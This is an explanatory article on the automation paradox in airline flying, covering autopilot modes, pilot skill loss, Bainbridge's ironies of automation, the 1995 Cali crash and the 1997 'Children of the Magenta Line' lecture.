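# The automation paradox in aviation: pilot skill loss, the "children of the magenta line" warning, and automation confusion in airline accidents

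## What do pilots do when the aircraft flies itself?

Cockpit automation is the group of systems that can hold an airliner on a flight path, set its engine thrust and steer it along a stored route while the pilots' hands are off the controls. On a modern airliner, these systems do most of the flying between take-off and landing. In its 2013 report, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a US panel drawn from regulators, airlines, manufacturers and universities, said they had contributed significantly to the safety record of air transport. They also appear in accident reports. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA researcher Charles Billings (1991) wrote that the industry saw both important benefits and a potential threat to safety in automation. Much of the debate since then has been about whether pilots lose the ability to fly by hand, whether they lose track of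 what the aircraft is doing, and how much training or better design can help.

A pilot guides an aircraft mainly by changing its pitch, bank and thrust. Elevators on the tail change the pitch by raising or lowering the nose. Ailerons on the wings bank the aircraft, which makes it turn and so changes its track over the ground. Levers between the seats set the thrust. The automation works through the same controls.

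An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. At any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, and the captain and first officer can take either role. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is in control of the aircraft's path even with the autopilot on, and should avoid any task that distracts from it. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations, and takes control if the other pilot does not correct them. The pilot monitoring was formerly called the "pilot not flying". According to the FAA's *Recommendation 16-4*, US guidance moved away from that term in 2003 because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do.

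### The four systems and their levels

The flight director calculates how far the elevators and ailerons should move, and the autopilot uses motors and their drive circuits to move them. In a handbook on avionics, the FAA describes the flight director as the brain of the pair. With the autopilot off, the flight director still shows its results as guidance bars on the pilot's display, and the pilot can fly by hand by keeping the bars centred. A pilot who does this is moving the controls but not working out how far to move them.

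The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust either at a fixed value or at whatever value keeps the chosen speed. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the route with its speed and altitude limits. It can steer the aircraft along that route through the autopilot, and the cockpit map shows the route as a magenta line.

Pilots give instructions to these systems in two places. Knobs at the top centre of the instrument panel set heading, speed, altitude and rate of descent, and the aircraft responds at once. The FMS has a keyboard and screen lower down, which take longer to use and govern what happens later in the flight. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation*, an undated briefing note for crews, calls guidance from the knobs "selected" and guidance from the stored route "managed".

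Instructors often group the ways of flying an aircraft into levels of automation; a 1997 American Airlines lecture had three. A four-level version starts with raw data, which means flying from the basic instruments without the autopilot or flight director. The second level is hand flying with the flight director's guidance bars. In the third, the autopilot follows selected targets, and in the fourth, the autopilot and autothrottle follow the programmed route. Airbus uses these levels in a safety rule. If the aircraft is not on the intended path, the crew should step down to a more direct level until it is, and only then sort out the programming.

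The FAA considers the ladder of automation levels too simple, because pilots can switch the systems on and off independently. A pilot can fly by hand with the autothrottle on and the guidance bars off, or leave the autopilot on and move the thrust levers by hand, and neither is clearly the higher level. The FAA advises airlines to set fixed definitions only for the two extremes, everything on and everything off, and to teach pilots which combination suits which situation.

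### Modes, and how pitch and thrust share the work

A mode is the rule that the autopilot or autothrottle is following at a given moment, such as holding a speed or holding a rate of descent. To see why there have to be several, it helps to think about energy. An aircraft stores energy as height and as speed. The engines add energy, drag removes it, and the pilot can trade one form for the other by raising or lowering the nose. Per unit of weight, the total is

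E = h + V²/2g

where h is height, V is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An airliner that slows from 250 knots to 140 knots for landing has to lose as much energy as it would in descending about 1,900 feet at constant speed. A crew who arrive both too high and too fast therefore cannot solve the problem by pointing the nose down, since that only turns the extra height into extra speed.

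The automation uses two controls, pitch and thrust, to manage speed and vertical path, and it can pair them in two ways. In a descent with the engines at idle, the elevators hold the speed by raising the nose if the aircraft is fast and lowering it if it is slow, and the rate of descent is whatever results. In level flight, or on a fixed slope towards a runway, the elevators hold the path and the engines have to hold the speed. The FAA calls these speed-on-pitch and speed-on-thrust, and wants pilots to be able to tell from the display which one applies. If the elevators are holding the path and the thrust stays at idle, nothing is holding the speed, and the aircraft can slow down while the altimeter still shows the expected altitude.

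The mode display, which pilots call the flight mode annunciator, is a strip of abbreviations across the top of the screen that shows attitude, speed and altitude. On the Airbus A320 it has five columns, and the first three show thrust, vertical and lateral modes. Active modes appear in green and armed modes in cyan, and a white box surrounds any new mode for ten seconds, according to FlyByWire's *Flight Mode Annunciator*, a manual from a flight-simulator project. An armed mode waits for a condition, such as reaching a radio beam, before it takes effect. Pressing a button does not guarantee that the intended mode has engaged, so training programmes teach pilots to look at the display after every selection, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, an article in an online safety reference.

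In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, an advisory committee described the display as the source for "who is doing what". The committee also blamed aircraft and avionics manufacturers for making that hard to follow by creating too many modes and sub-modes, with complicated links between them.

### An ordinary descent and approach

When an A320 is in cruise with all its automation on, the crew prepare for the descent by entering the arrival route and forecast winds into the FMS. The computer then calculates the descent path backwards, from a point 1,000 feet above the ground, where it assumes the aircraft will be at its final approach speed, to the point where the descent should begin. The table below follows the division of work that Airbus sets out in its briefing note and in *Control your Speed… During Descent, Approach and Landing*.

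| Stage | Elevators hold | Thrust | Track comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed descent, idle part | The calculated path | Idle, unless speed falls to a lower limit | The FMS route |
| Open descent | The target speed | Idle | The FMS route or a selected heading |
| Vertical speed mode | The chosen rate of descent | Holds the target speed | The FMS route or a selected heading |
| Level flight | The altitude | Holds the target speed | The FMS route or a selected heading |
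| Final approach | The glide slope beam | Holds the approach speed | The localizer beam |

In a sample procedure that the FAA committee attached to its recommendation, a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, and the pilot monitoring reads the clearance back by radio. The pilot flying sets 5,000 on the panel, points to the figure on the display and says it aloud. The pilot monitoring checks the figure, points to it and repeats it. The pilot flying then selects a descent mode and confirms on the mode display that it has engaged. The pilot monitoring also checks the mode display and confirms that the aircraft is following the right path.

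In a managed descent, the speed can drift up to 20 knots either side of its target while the aircraft keeps to the calculated path. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the speed may reach its upper limit, and the aircraft then leaves the path to avoid going faster. To correct this, the crew have to manually extend the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that add drag.

Suppose the controller turns the aircraft off its route to make room for other traffic. The pilot flying selects a heading. Managed descent works only along the FMS route, so the aircraft needs a different vertical mode. The pilot can steepen the path by selecting a higher speed in open descent or a higher rate of descent in vertical speed mode.

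A thousand feet before the aircraft levels off, one pilot calls "6,000 for 5,000" and the other confirms it. Soon afterwards, the vertical mode automatically changes to altitude capture, and then to altitude hold. If the aircraft was in open descent, the engines now control its speed instead of the elevators. One pilot is supposed to call out the altitude capture when it appears. The committee reported that such callouts improved crews' awareness in trials, but crews tend to drop them when they are busy.

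The crew slow the aircraft in stages and extend the flaps, which let the wing carry the weight at lower speeds. The pilot flying arms the approach mode so that the autopilot will follow two radio beams once it picks them up, the localizer, which marks the runway centreline, and the glide slope, which marks the descent path. Airbus advises checking the capture against raw data, because a transmitter under maintenance can steadily and falsely indicate that the aircraft is on the glide slope. At 1,000 feet the aircraft should be at its approach speed, with the wheels down and the flaps set for landing.

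The pilot flying then usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. According to the FAA, take-off and landing are usually the only times airline pilots control the aircraft manually. For the rest of the flight they choose modes, predict what each will do next, and check those predictions against the instruments, which Airbus calls "flying with your eyes".

### The stall and the systems that guard against it

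A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, typically around 15 degrees according to SKYbrary's *Stall*. Beyond that point, the air no longer flows smoothly along the upper surface and lift drops suddenly. This is a stall, which has nothing to do with the engines stopping. A falling aircraft can be fully stalled even with its nose level, because the air is reaching the wing from below.

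Lift is proportional to the square of the speed multiplied by a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack, so a slower aircraft must fly at a larger angle to carry the same weight. At half the speed, the wing needs four times the coefficient. Turning also adds to the load. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, the wing has to support about 1.4 times the weight, which raises the stall speed by about 19 per cent. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) therefore warns pilots that the stall speed marked on the airspeed indicator applies only to unaccelerated flight with the wings level, while the stall angle stays the same.

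When the engines are at idle and the autopilot is holding altitude, drag slows the aircraft. The autopilot raises the nose to keep lift equal to weight, but the larger angle of attack eventually produces more drag, and the speed falls faster. Adding thrust early enough stops this process. If the wing does stall, the pilot's most important action is to reduce the angle of attack, according to the FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017). This means lowering the nose even though the aircraft is already losing height. Airbus reports in *Stall Tests* (2023) that test pilots stall a new type hundreds of times during its development, and that recovery is immediate if the pilot applies the procedure correctly.

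Many airliners warn pilots of an approaching stall with a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. Some also have a stick pusher, which moves the elevators to lower the nose. Other aircraft warn the crew with a sound and a visual signal.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's stick and move the control surfaces, with no mechanical link between stick and surfaces. Flight envelope protection software can therefore keep the wing below the stall angle however hard the pilot pulls. For an urgent manoeuvre, such as avoiding the ground, Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) advises pulling the stick fully back if necessary and relying on the protection. If a stall warning sounds, though, the crew must start the stall recovery immediately, because the aircraft may have reverted to a state without the protection, in which a full pull can stall it.

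### What remains after a failure

Airbus aircraft have three main sets of rules for turning stick movements into aircraft movements, called normal, alternate and direct law. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320* lists the usual triggers for switching between them. Normal law, with all its protections, stays active after any single failure of a sensor, computer, or electrical or hydraulic system. Alternate law follows certain double or triple failures. Direct law comes mainly after two or three of the units that measure attitude and motion have failed. If all electrical power is lost, pilots still have the trim wheel and rudder pedals.

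In alternate law the stick and engines still work, but some or all of the protections are lost and the autopilot has probably disconnected. The autopilot, flight director and autothrottle depend on good airspeed data. On Airbus aircraft without a later modification, they need at least two independent sources that agree, and Airbus states that losing data from two of the air data units disables all three systems. The crew may then have to fly by hand, without guidance bars and with less protection against a stall, while still working out which instruments to believe. Aircraft with envelope protection stall less often than others, but when they do stall, it is typically after the protection has failed, according to the FAA.

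The automation paradox is that the systems which make airline flying safer and more precise also take away much of the practice and involvement pilots need when those systems fail. As automation improves, pilots have to take over less often and may be less prepared when they do.

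## Where did the idea of an automation paradox come from?

The idea developed in two papers of the early 1980s, one about airliners and the other mainly about industrial process plants. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote the first, *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). They said that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of a pilot's tasks, and that the question now was which ones engineers should automate. They suspected that cockpit automation had already "passed the point of optimality", so that automating more tasks might no longer make flying safer.

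Wiener and Curry did not want to stop automation. Crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since 1974, when the US Congress required airliners to carry a device that warns crews of approaching ground. Automation also saved fuel, and at one large US airline a 3 per cent saving could have raised profits by 23 per cent. They thought it unrealistic to call for a halt until researchers understood all the effects on crews. They asked designers to proceed carefully and to watch for signs of trouble in training and in service.

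### Automated control and automated monitoring

Wiener and Curry distinguished automating control, as an autopilot does, from automating monitoring, as a stall warning does. In the first case the pilot monitors the computer, and in the second the computer monitors the pilot. Designers can choose the level of each independently. A crew flying by hand with a full set of alarms has manual control and automated monitoring, while a crew watching an automatic landing has automated control and mostly manual monitoring. Wiener and Curry associated low levels of automation with high workload and fatigue, and high levels with boredom, complacency and declining competence.

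Either kind of automation can set off an accident. In 1979 a twin-propeller Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to stop pilots from shutting down the wrong engine. If an engine lost power, the device would turn that propeller's blades edge-on to the air to cut the drag. A hose in its sensing mechanism broke, and the device did this to the right-hand engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people on board. In Denver in 1976, a DC-9's stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall, went off during take-off although nothing was wrong. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they could hardly ignore this one at 150 knots. They tried to stop and ran off the end of the runway.

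Wiener and Curry's example of a crew who failed to monitor was Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 flying from New York to Miami on the clear night of 29 December 1972. As the crew prepared to land, a light that should have shown the position of the nose wheel did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west with the autopilot on while they looked into the problem. The captain and first officer pulled out the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, all three flight crew and a fourth person in the cockpit became engrossed in the fault.

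Meanwhile the autopilot had stopped holding the altitude, and the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral. A chime sounded to warn that the aircraft had left 2,000 feet. A radar operator in Miami saw the altitude falling, but asked the crew an ambiguous question that did not alert them. The aircraft hit the Everglades at 23:42, about 19 miles from the airport. Of the 176 people aboard, 101 died, two of them some time after the crash.

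The NTSB's 1973 report, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida, December 29, 1972*, gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of flight and to detect the descent "soon enough to prevent impact with the ground" (quoted in This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972*). Wiener and Curry went slightly further, writing that the crew never detected the descent. The FAA's accident summary, *Lockheed Model L-1011*, describes how the autopilot was inadvertently disconnected and how the crew divided their duties badly.

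Flight 401 is good evidence that a crew can miss a quiet change in the automation, but not that pilots had forgotten how to fly. Levelling off is among the simplest things a pilot does, and this crew did not know they needed to. Wiener and Curry attributed the danger partly to the way autopilots fail. They described a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic that the crew did not act until the aircraft was in a steep spiral. It lost 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

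### Early reports of lost skill

Wiener and Curry had much less evidence about the loss of flying skill. They said that no accident or incident report had yet cited it as a contributing factor, so they relied on accounts from people who trained pilots. Co-pilots on wide-body jets, which had sophisticated autopilots and autothrottles, were gaining enough seniority to become captains on older, narrow-body jets that lacked them. Trainers noticed that these co-pilots had lost some skill. The trainers believed they had solved the problem by asking the co-pilots to switch off the automation for a while before the move, and many pilots were already doing so on their own.

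One training manager wrote that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011 became inactive or complacent when they returned to the Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their route training time. The manager was describing their attitude, not a loss of hand-flying skill. These pilots were also changing aircraft and learning to command, and nobody had measured their flying before and after. The reports were a good reason to do research, and Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills decline without use, what affects the rate, whether periodic practice prevents the loss, how often pilots would need it, and whether a simple simulator could be used instead of the aircraft.

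They also asked how the reliability of equipment affects the people who supervise it. If it fails often, they reasoned, operators expect trouble and get good at handling it. If it almost never fails, operators have little to detect. They thought the insidious case might lie in between, where equipment is reliable enough that people trust it but still fails often enough to catch them unprepared.

### Bainbridge's argument

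Three years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, came to a different view about the most reliable systems. She was writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which investigators had blamed partly on operator error. Strauch (2017), in a tribute that borrows the title of her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems. In that paper, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this would not remove the problem, because designers make errors too, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

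The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and she sorted them into two kinds. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and thinking skill to work out what has failed.

Manual skills fade without use, starting with the judgement of how far to move a control and when. Skilled plant operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching a machine do the work may be like a beginner again, having to wait and see what each action does. That operator may not be able to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the process or from a clumsy correction.

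The knowledge that operators need for diagnosis also weakens with disuse, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She did not expect classroom teaching to replace practice, because operators develop this knowledge by acting on a process and seeing the results.

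Operators also keep a mental picture of what the process is doing at the moment. It consists more of predictions and decisions they have already worked out than of instrument readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

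Bainbridge thought that operators could not avoid these problems by monitoring closely. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happened. Alarms can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer that the company installed because it makes decisions better than the person does.

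Finally, Bainbridge argued that when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the process may need unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither. She called this a paradox, because automation gives people a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

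She also warned that the new systems relied on experience that later operators would not have. Most of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had first run them by hand.

The paper takes some of its examples from the flight deck but is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge advised shutting a plant down automatically if that was simple and cheap, but a crew cannot shut down an aircraft in flight while they think the problem over; they have to stabilise it. However, pilots still flew most take-offs and landings by hand, which gave them manual practice that many plant operators lacked. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, and said that if this seemed laughable, operators would need simulators. She added that instructors cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. She thought it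 ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

By November 2016, according to Strauch, 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper, against 564 for Wiener and Curry's.

### What pilots said about the new cockpits

The Boeing 767 entered airline service while Bainbridge was revising her paper, and it let researchers study how a much more automated cockpit affected crews. For *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) collected questionnaires from pilots at three airlines in 1983 and analysed 102 of them. The project also included interviews with about 20 pilots and 8 check pilots, and an observer rode in the cockpit on roughly 40 ordinary flights.

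Most of these pilots liked the aircraft and found the automation useful, but 80 per cent agreed that overusing it harms pilots' skills, and 63 per cent were concerned about their own. Eighty-seven per cent said they flew part of every trip by hand to keep in practice. Curry concluded that the data did not indicate any loss of skill.

This is weak evidence against Bainbridge. Curry asked pilots about their flying but did not test it. The median pilot had 13,500 hours of flying time but only about 100 on the 767, so manual skills had had little time to fade. These pilots belonged to the manually trained first generation whose skills Bainbridge thought automated systems relied on. They also usually kept the flight director on when they flew by hand, so they were practising only part of the task. Curry did report that co-pilots moving from wide-body jets to command of older types had at first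 failed their training more often than airlines expected, and that failures fell once pilots began to prepare with more manual flying. If that is right, the co-pilots had lost some skill but could regain it with practice.

The more immediate problem was that the automation surprised pilots. About a quarter of the pilots had been confused by how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, or had seen others confused by it. Almost everyone had met one such case, which occurred when the aircraft was climbing fast towards a low altitude limit. The autopilot began to level off about 1,500 feet below the limit, just as a controller cleared the crew to climb higher. The crew set the new altitude, but the aircraft levelled off at the old one and the engines throttled back. The observer saw this on at least four flights, and it surprised both pilots every time.

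Some pilots surprised by the automation tried to fix the problem by reprogramming it, which could make things worse. Curry thought it would often have been smoother to turn everything off, fly by hand and turn the systems back on one at a time. Few pilots had practised this, because instructors spent their time making sure students could work the automation.

Curry also offered an explanation for poor monitoring that Bainbridge had not given. Pilots who stop scanning their instruments while flying by hand learn to scan better, because the aircraft soon drifts off course. When the autopilot is flying, neglecting the instruments has no consequence unless the autopilot also fails in those few moments, so pilots can monitor badly for years without finding out.

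Wiener (1989) followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, and published the results as *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. In a conference paper the next year, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the new cockpits required less physical work from pilots and more planning, choosing and monitoring. The equipment was very reliable, but it created opportunities for new and more serious errors.

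### From research to guidelines

In 1991 Billings tried to turn these findings into rules for designers. He started from the premise that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight and so must be in command of it. To command the flight they have to be involved in it, which requires keeping them informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The automation should monitor the pilots too, because people also fail, and each needs to know the other's intent in order to check it.

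These rules deal much more with involvement and understanding than with skill at the controls. Billings was fairly relaxed about the skills of current pilots. Two-pilot, highly automated jets had been flying for ten years, and US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. There was no evidence so far that pilots moving to a less automated type could not restore their skills with some extra manual flying beforehand. But Billings shared Bainbridge's worry about whether the next generation, having flown little except highly automated aircraft, would cope as well when some of the automation was out of order. Regulations allowed airlines to send aircraft out in that condition, and the certification flights that tested it could cover only some of the possible failures and some of the pilots.

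The FAA took up the subject after an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 while its crew and autopilot were making opposing control inputs. It set up a team with members from NASA and the European aviation authorities, and advisers from three universities. In *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team reported that highly automated jets generally had a better safety record than the generation before them. It also found weaknesses across manufacturers and airlines in how crews managed the automation and kept track of what it was doing. Pilots repeatedly told the team that they had asked, "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

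The report gave less attention to manual flying. The team was concerned that skills were degrading in pilots who used automation frequently, and in long-haul pilots, who might have only a few chances a month to take off and land by hand. It based this concern on incidents, accidents, and talks with pilots and airlines, and had not run any experiments. Its most concrete examples were upsets at high altitude in the MD-11 and the A300-600. The autopilot had disengaged, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft that was out of trim, meaning it would not hold its attitude without a steady force on the controls. Few of them knew how an airliner handles at that height. They may never have learned this skill, in which case they would need new training as well as more practice.

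The FAA team wanted airlines to teach crews when to use the automation, how to move between its levels and how to return to flying by hand, and to treat these skills as basic airmanship. It also found continuous and intense economic pressure to shorten training, or at least not to lengthen it. Bainbridge had argued that better automation might require more investment in the operator, and the team feared that the industry was investing less.

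### Which steps can researchers check?

Part of Bainbridge's argument follows from how the system is set up. As long as airlines keep pilots aboard to supervise automation, pilots will have to monitor it and sometimes take over from it. Other parts are claims about people, which could be wrong, or could be true of plant operators but not of pilots.

In 1983, the limit on vigilance had the longest experimental record, but "impossible" is a strong word for what the experiments showed. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that most of this research tested perception, such as noticing a light, while a pilot monitoring a flight has to calculate, remember and compare. They listed it as an open question whether that kind of monitoring gets worse with time.

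Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed a failure sooner when they were in control. Bainbridge's own paper includes studies with more mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where much more was going on. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the trouble lay outside the aircraft. They planned more when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think. Automation can therefore leave pilots without a clear picture of the situation, but it can also help them form one when their workload is heavy.

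The claim that skill fades is the easiest to test, and later researchers tested it with airline pilots in simulators. Such tests need to treat keeping a needle centred and working out which instrument has failed as separate skills, because they may fade at different rates. Researchers can also measure how long pilots need to rebuild their understanding of the situation. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes came from control rooms, and her paper gives no figure for cockpits.

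Her conclusion about training is harder to test, because it depends on how several of these effects combine. The rate of accidents that follow a takeover is

accident rate = f × p

where f is how often crews have to take over and p is the probability that they then fail. Better automation lowers f. Bainbridge's claim is that it also raises p. Suppose, with invented figures, that f falls from one flight in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while p rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Crews who have to take over now fail five times as often, yet the accident rate halves, from one flight in 100,000 to one in 200,000.

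The good safety record that Billings and the FAA team described is therefore compatible with everything Bainbridge said about the operator. It shows that automation has been worth having, but not whether pilots have become worse at taking over. To find that out, researchers have to measure p directly, by turning off the automation in an aircraft or simulator and watching how pilots fly.

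## What did the 1997 "children of the magenta line" lecture warn against?

On the night of 20 December 1995, while the FAA team was still working on its report, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Flight 965 from Miami was carrying 163 people, and 159 of them died. Colombia's official *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996) found that the aircraft had no faults and the weather played no part. The captain, 57, had flown for 13,000 hours, and the first officer, 39, had flown for 5,800. Each had more than 2,200 hours on the 757 and the closely related 767, and their colleagues thought both were proficient with the FMS. Flight 965 is a clear example of the problem that a captain at the same airline described sixteen months later, in the lecture that made "children of the magenta line" a common phrase among pilots.

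### One letter in the flight management system

Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet. Its controllers had no radar, so they relied entirely on pilots to report their positions. Flight 965 had left Miami about two hours late, and the captain wanted to hurry, apparently so that the cabin crew would get their required rest.

The crew had programmed an approach to runway 01, from the south. At 21:36 the controller asked whether they could land on runway 19 instead, straight in from the north. The first officer, who was flying, said they would have to "scramble to get down", but the two pilots agreed within four seconds. They now had less distance in which to descend, a new chart to read and a new approach to set up.

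By then the captain had already misprogrammed the route. The controller had cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach to runway 19 begins. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and programmed the FMS to do so. The FMS deleted every point in between, including Tulua. Boeing had developed a software change that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

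The captain next asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the end of runway 19, and the controller agreed. The approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R. One of the pilots entered R into the FMS, which listed 12 beacons with that identifier, starting with the nearest. The pilot picked the first, which was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles east-northeast of Cali.

Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had assigned the letter R to both the Rozo and Romeo beacons, but the database could not hold two entries under one identifier. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the database, gave the letter to Romeo because Bogotá is the larger city. A pilot who wanted Rozo had to type all four letters. Jeppesen also supplied the chart, and the crew did not know that it differed from the database.

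The pilots could still have caught the error on the map. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a dashed white line ran off the display to the east-northeast. When they executed the change, the line became solid magenta and the aircraft turned to follow it. American required pilots to check the coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before executing a change of course. This crew did neither. Aeronautica Civil attributed this mainly to the time pressure the crew had created for themselves.

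The 757 turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked, "Uh, where are we?" Both pilots tried to work out their position from the Tulua beacon, but it was behind them, and the map showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot requested them. Nearly two minutes later the captain was still trying to call up Tulua on the FMS. Pilots can often clear up confusion with the FMS by continuing to work at it, and the investigators thought the captain expected to do so again.

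Meanwhile the crew had turned right to get back to the runway's centreline, but they were now so far east that mountains were in the way. At 21:40:56 the captain suggested going direct to Rozo and offered to enter it. Nineteen seconds later the ground-proximity warning sounded. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, following American's procedure, but neither pilot noticed that the speedbrakes were still out from the descent. The recording ended 13 seconds after the warning, and the aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet. An initial performance study suggested that the aircraft might have cleared the ridge if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second into the climb.

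The pilots had lost track of where they were and kept using the FMS to find out. Little in this sequence suggests that they could not handle the aircraft. Aeronautica Civil listed their failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the FMS became confusing among the probable causes. It also listed two design problems as contributing factors, the software that dropped Tulua and the different names on the chart and in the database.

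American had already warned its pilots about this in a training session based on a 1992 accident, in which a Thai Airways Airbus A310 hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were busy with the FMS. The session reached well over 95 per cent of American's pilots, probably including the Cali crew. The airline had also begun advising crews to use their charts, and to disengage the FMS partly or completely if it was making a confusing situation worse. Aeronautica Civil concluded that informing crews of the hazard and advising them to turn off the automation was insufficient, because pilots who have lost track of the situation cannot be expected to realise that they have.

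### The lecture and its rule

In 1996 American Airlines asked Captain Warren Vanderburgh to address a run of accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from how pilots used automation, according to *Stepping down in automation*, an Air Facts Journal article by John Bone, who flew the 757 for 18 years. Vanderburgh, who had flown for the US Air Force for 27 years, taught a class called "Children of the Magenta Line" at the airline's training academy in Dallas in April 1997. A video of it later spread among pilots around the world.

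In American's own classes, some of the pilots in Vanderburgh's audience had learned to rely on the FMS. In an online forum thread, *Children of Magenta*, a pilot who joined the airline in 1991 recalls that training on the 767 concentrated on programming. Crews complained that they had to "build" each approach, with both pilots looking down in bad weather to make the magenta line look right. The pilot says that after Cali, the chief pilot told crews to turn the automation off and fly if they needed to. This is one person's memory, and American had started giving that advice before the crash, but it suggests that the airline's training had sent pilots conflicting messages about automation.

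Vanderburgh called the problem automation dependency. An automation-dependent pilot, by his definition, does not select the proper level of automation for the task and loses awareness of the situation, often after becoming overloaded. He described three levels:

- At the lowest level, the pilot flies the aircraft by hand.
- At the middle level, the pilot gives the autopilot short-term targets, such as a heading or a rate of descent.
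- At the highest level, the FMS steers the aircraft through the autopilot, often for hours.

Vanderburgh's rule was to step down a level of automation when the workload rises or the plan changes. Programming a route takes many keystrokes and several checks, which is worthwhile if the aircraft will follow the route for an hour but not if it has to turn within seconds. He argued that automation cannot respond flexibly to unexpected changes in the flight path, and that using a lower level should then reduce the workload and leave pilots time to keep track of what is happening. Curry had recommended much the same in 1985 for pilots surprised by the automation.

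A late runway change shows how the rule works. Suppose an aircraft is ten miles from the airport at 180 knots, descending at 1,000 feet a minute, when the controller assigns a different runway. To reprogram the FMS, one pilot has to find the new runway and approach in the menus, close any gap in the route, check the points against the chart and get the other pilot's agreement. If that takes a minute, the aircraft travels three miles and loses 1,000 feet while the autopilot still follows the old plan. If the second pilot leans over to help, neither pilot is watching the flight path.

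If the crew step down to a lower level of automation instead, the pilot flying uses a knob to set a heading that will meet the new runway's centreline, engages heading mode, selects a suitable rate of descent and checks the mode display. This takes a few seconds. The other pilot can then get out the chart and tune the radio beam for the new runway. If the runway is in sight, the pilot flying can step down again by disconnecting the autopilot, and land by hand without reprogramming anything.

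Vanderburgh gave the example of an approach to runway 13R on a clear day. In a transcript posted as *Aviation Video*, one pilot asks the other to enter the runway's instrument approach into the computer. The airport is in sight, aircraft overhead are landing on another runway, and another aircraft is just ahead. Vanderburgh asked what the computer could provide that the crew did not already have. He said, half joking, that pilots had come to believe the aircraft would not fly without magenta lines on the map and a magenta flight director to steer them.

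He also gave the example of a pilot who responded to a traffic conflict with the autopilot's vertical speed mode. Deener retells this in *Magenta line*, a column for private pilots, and summarizes the advice for low altitude. A pilot who is asking "What's it doing now?" should disconnect the automation and stabilize the flight path before investigating. A slide from the lecture, reproduced in the software blog post *Children of the Magenta* (2013), warned that crews were returning to the autopilot to try to rescue a deteriorating situation, and that an autopilot and autothrottle, however good, cannot recover an aircraft from a critical attitude.

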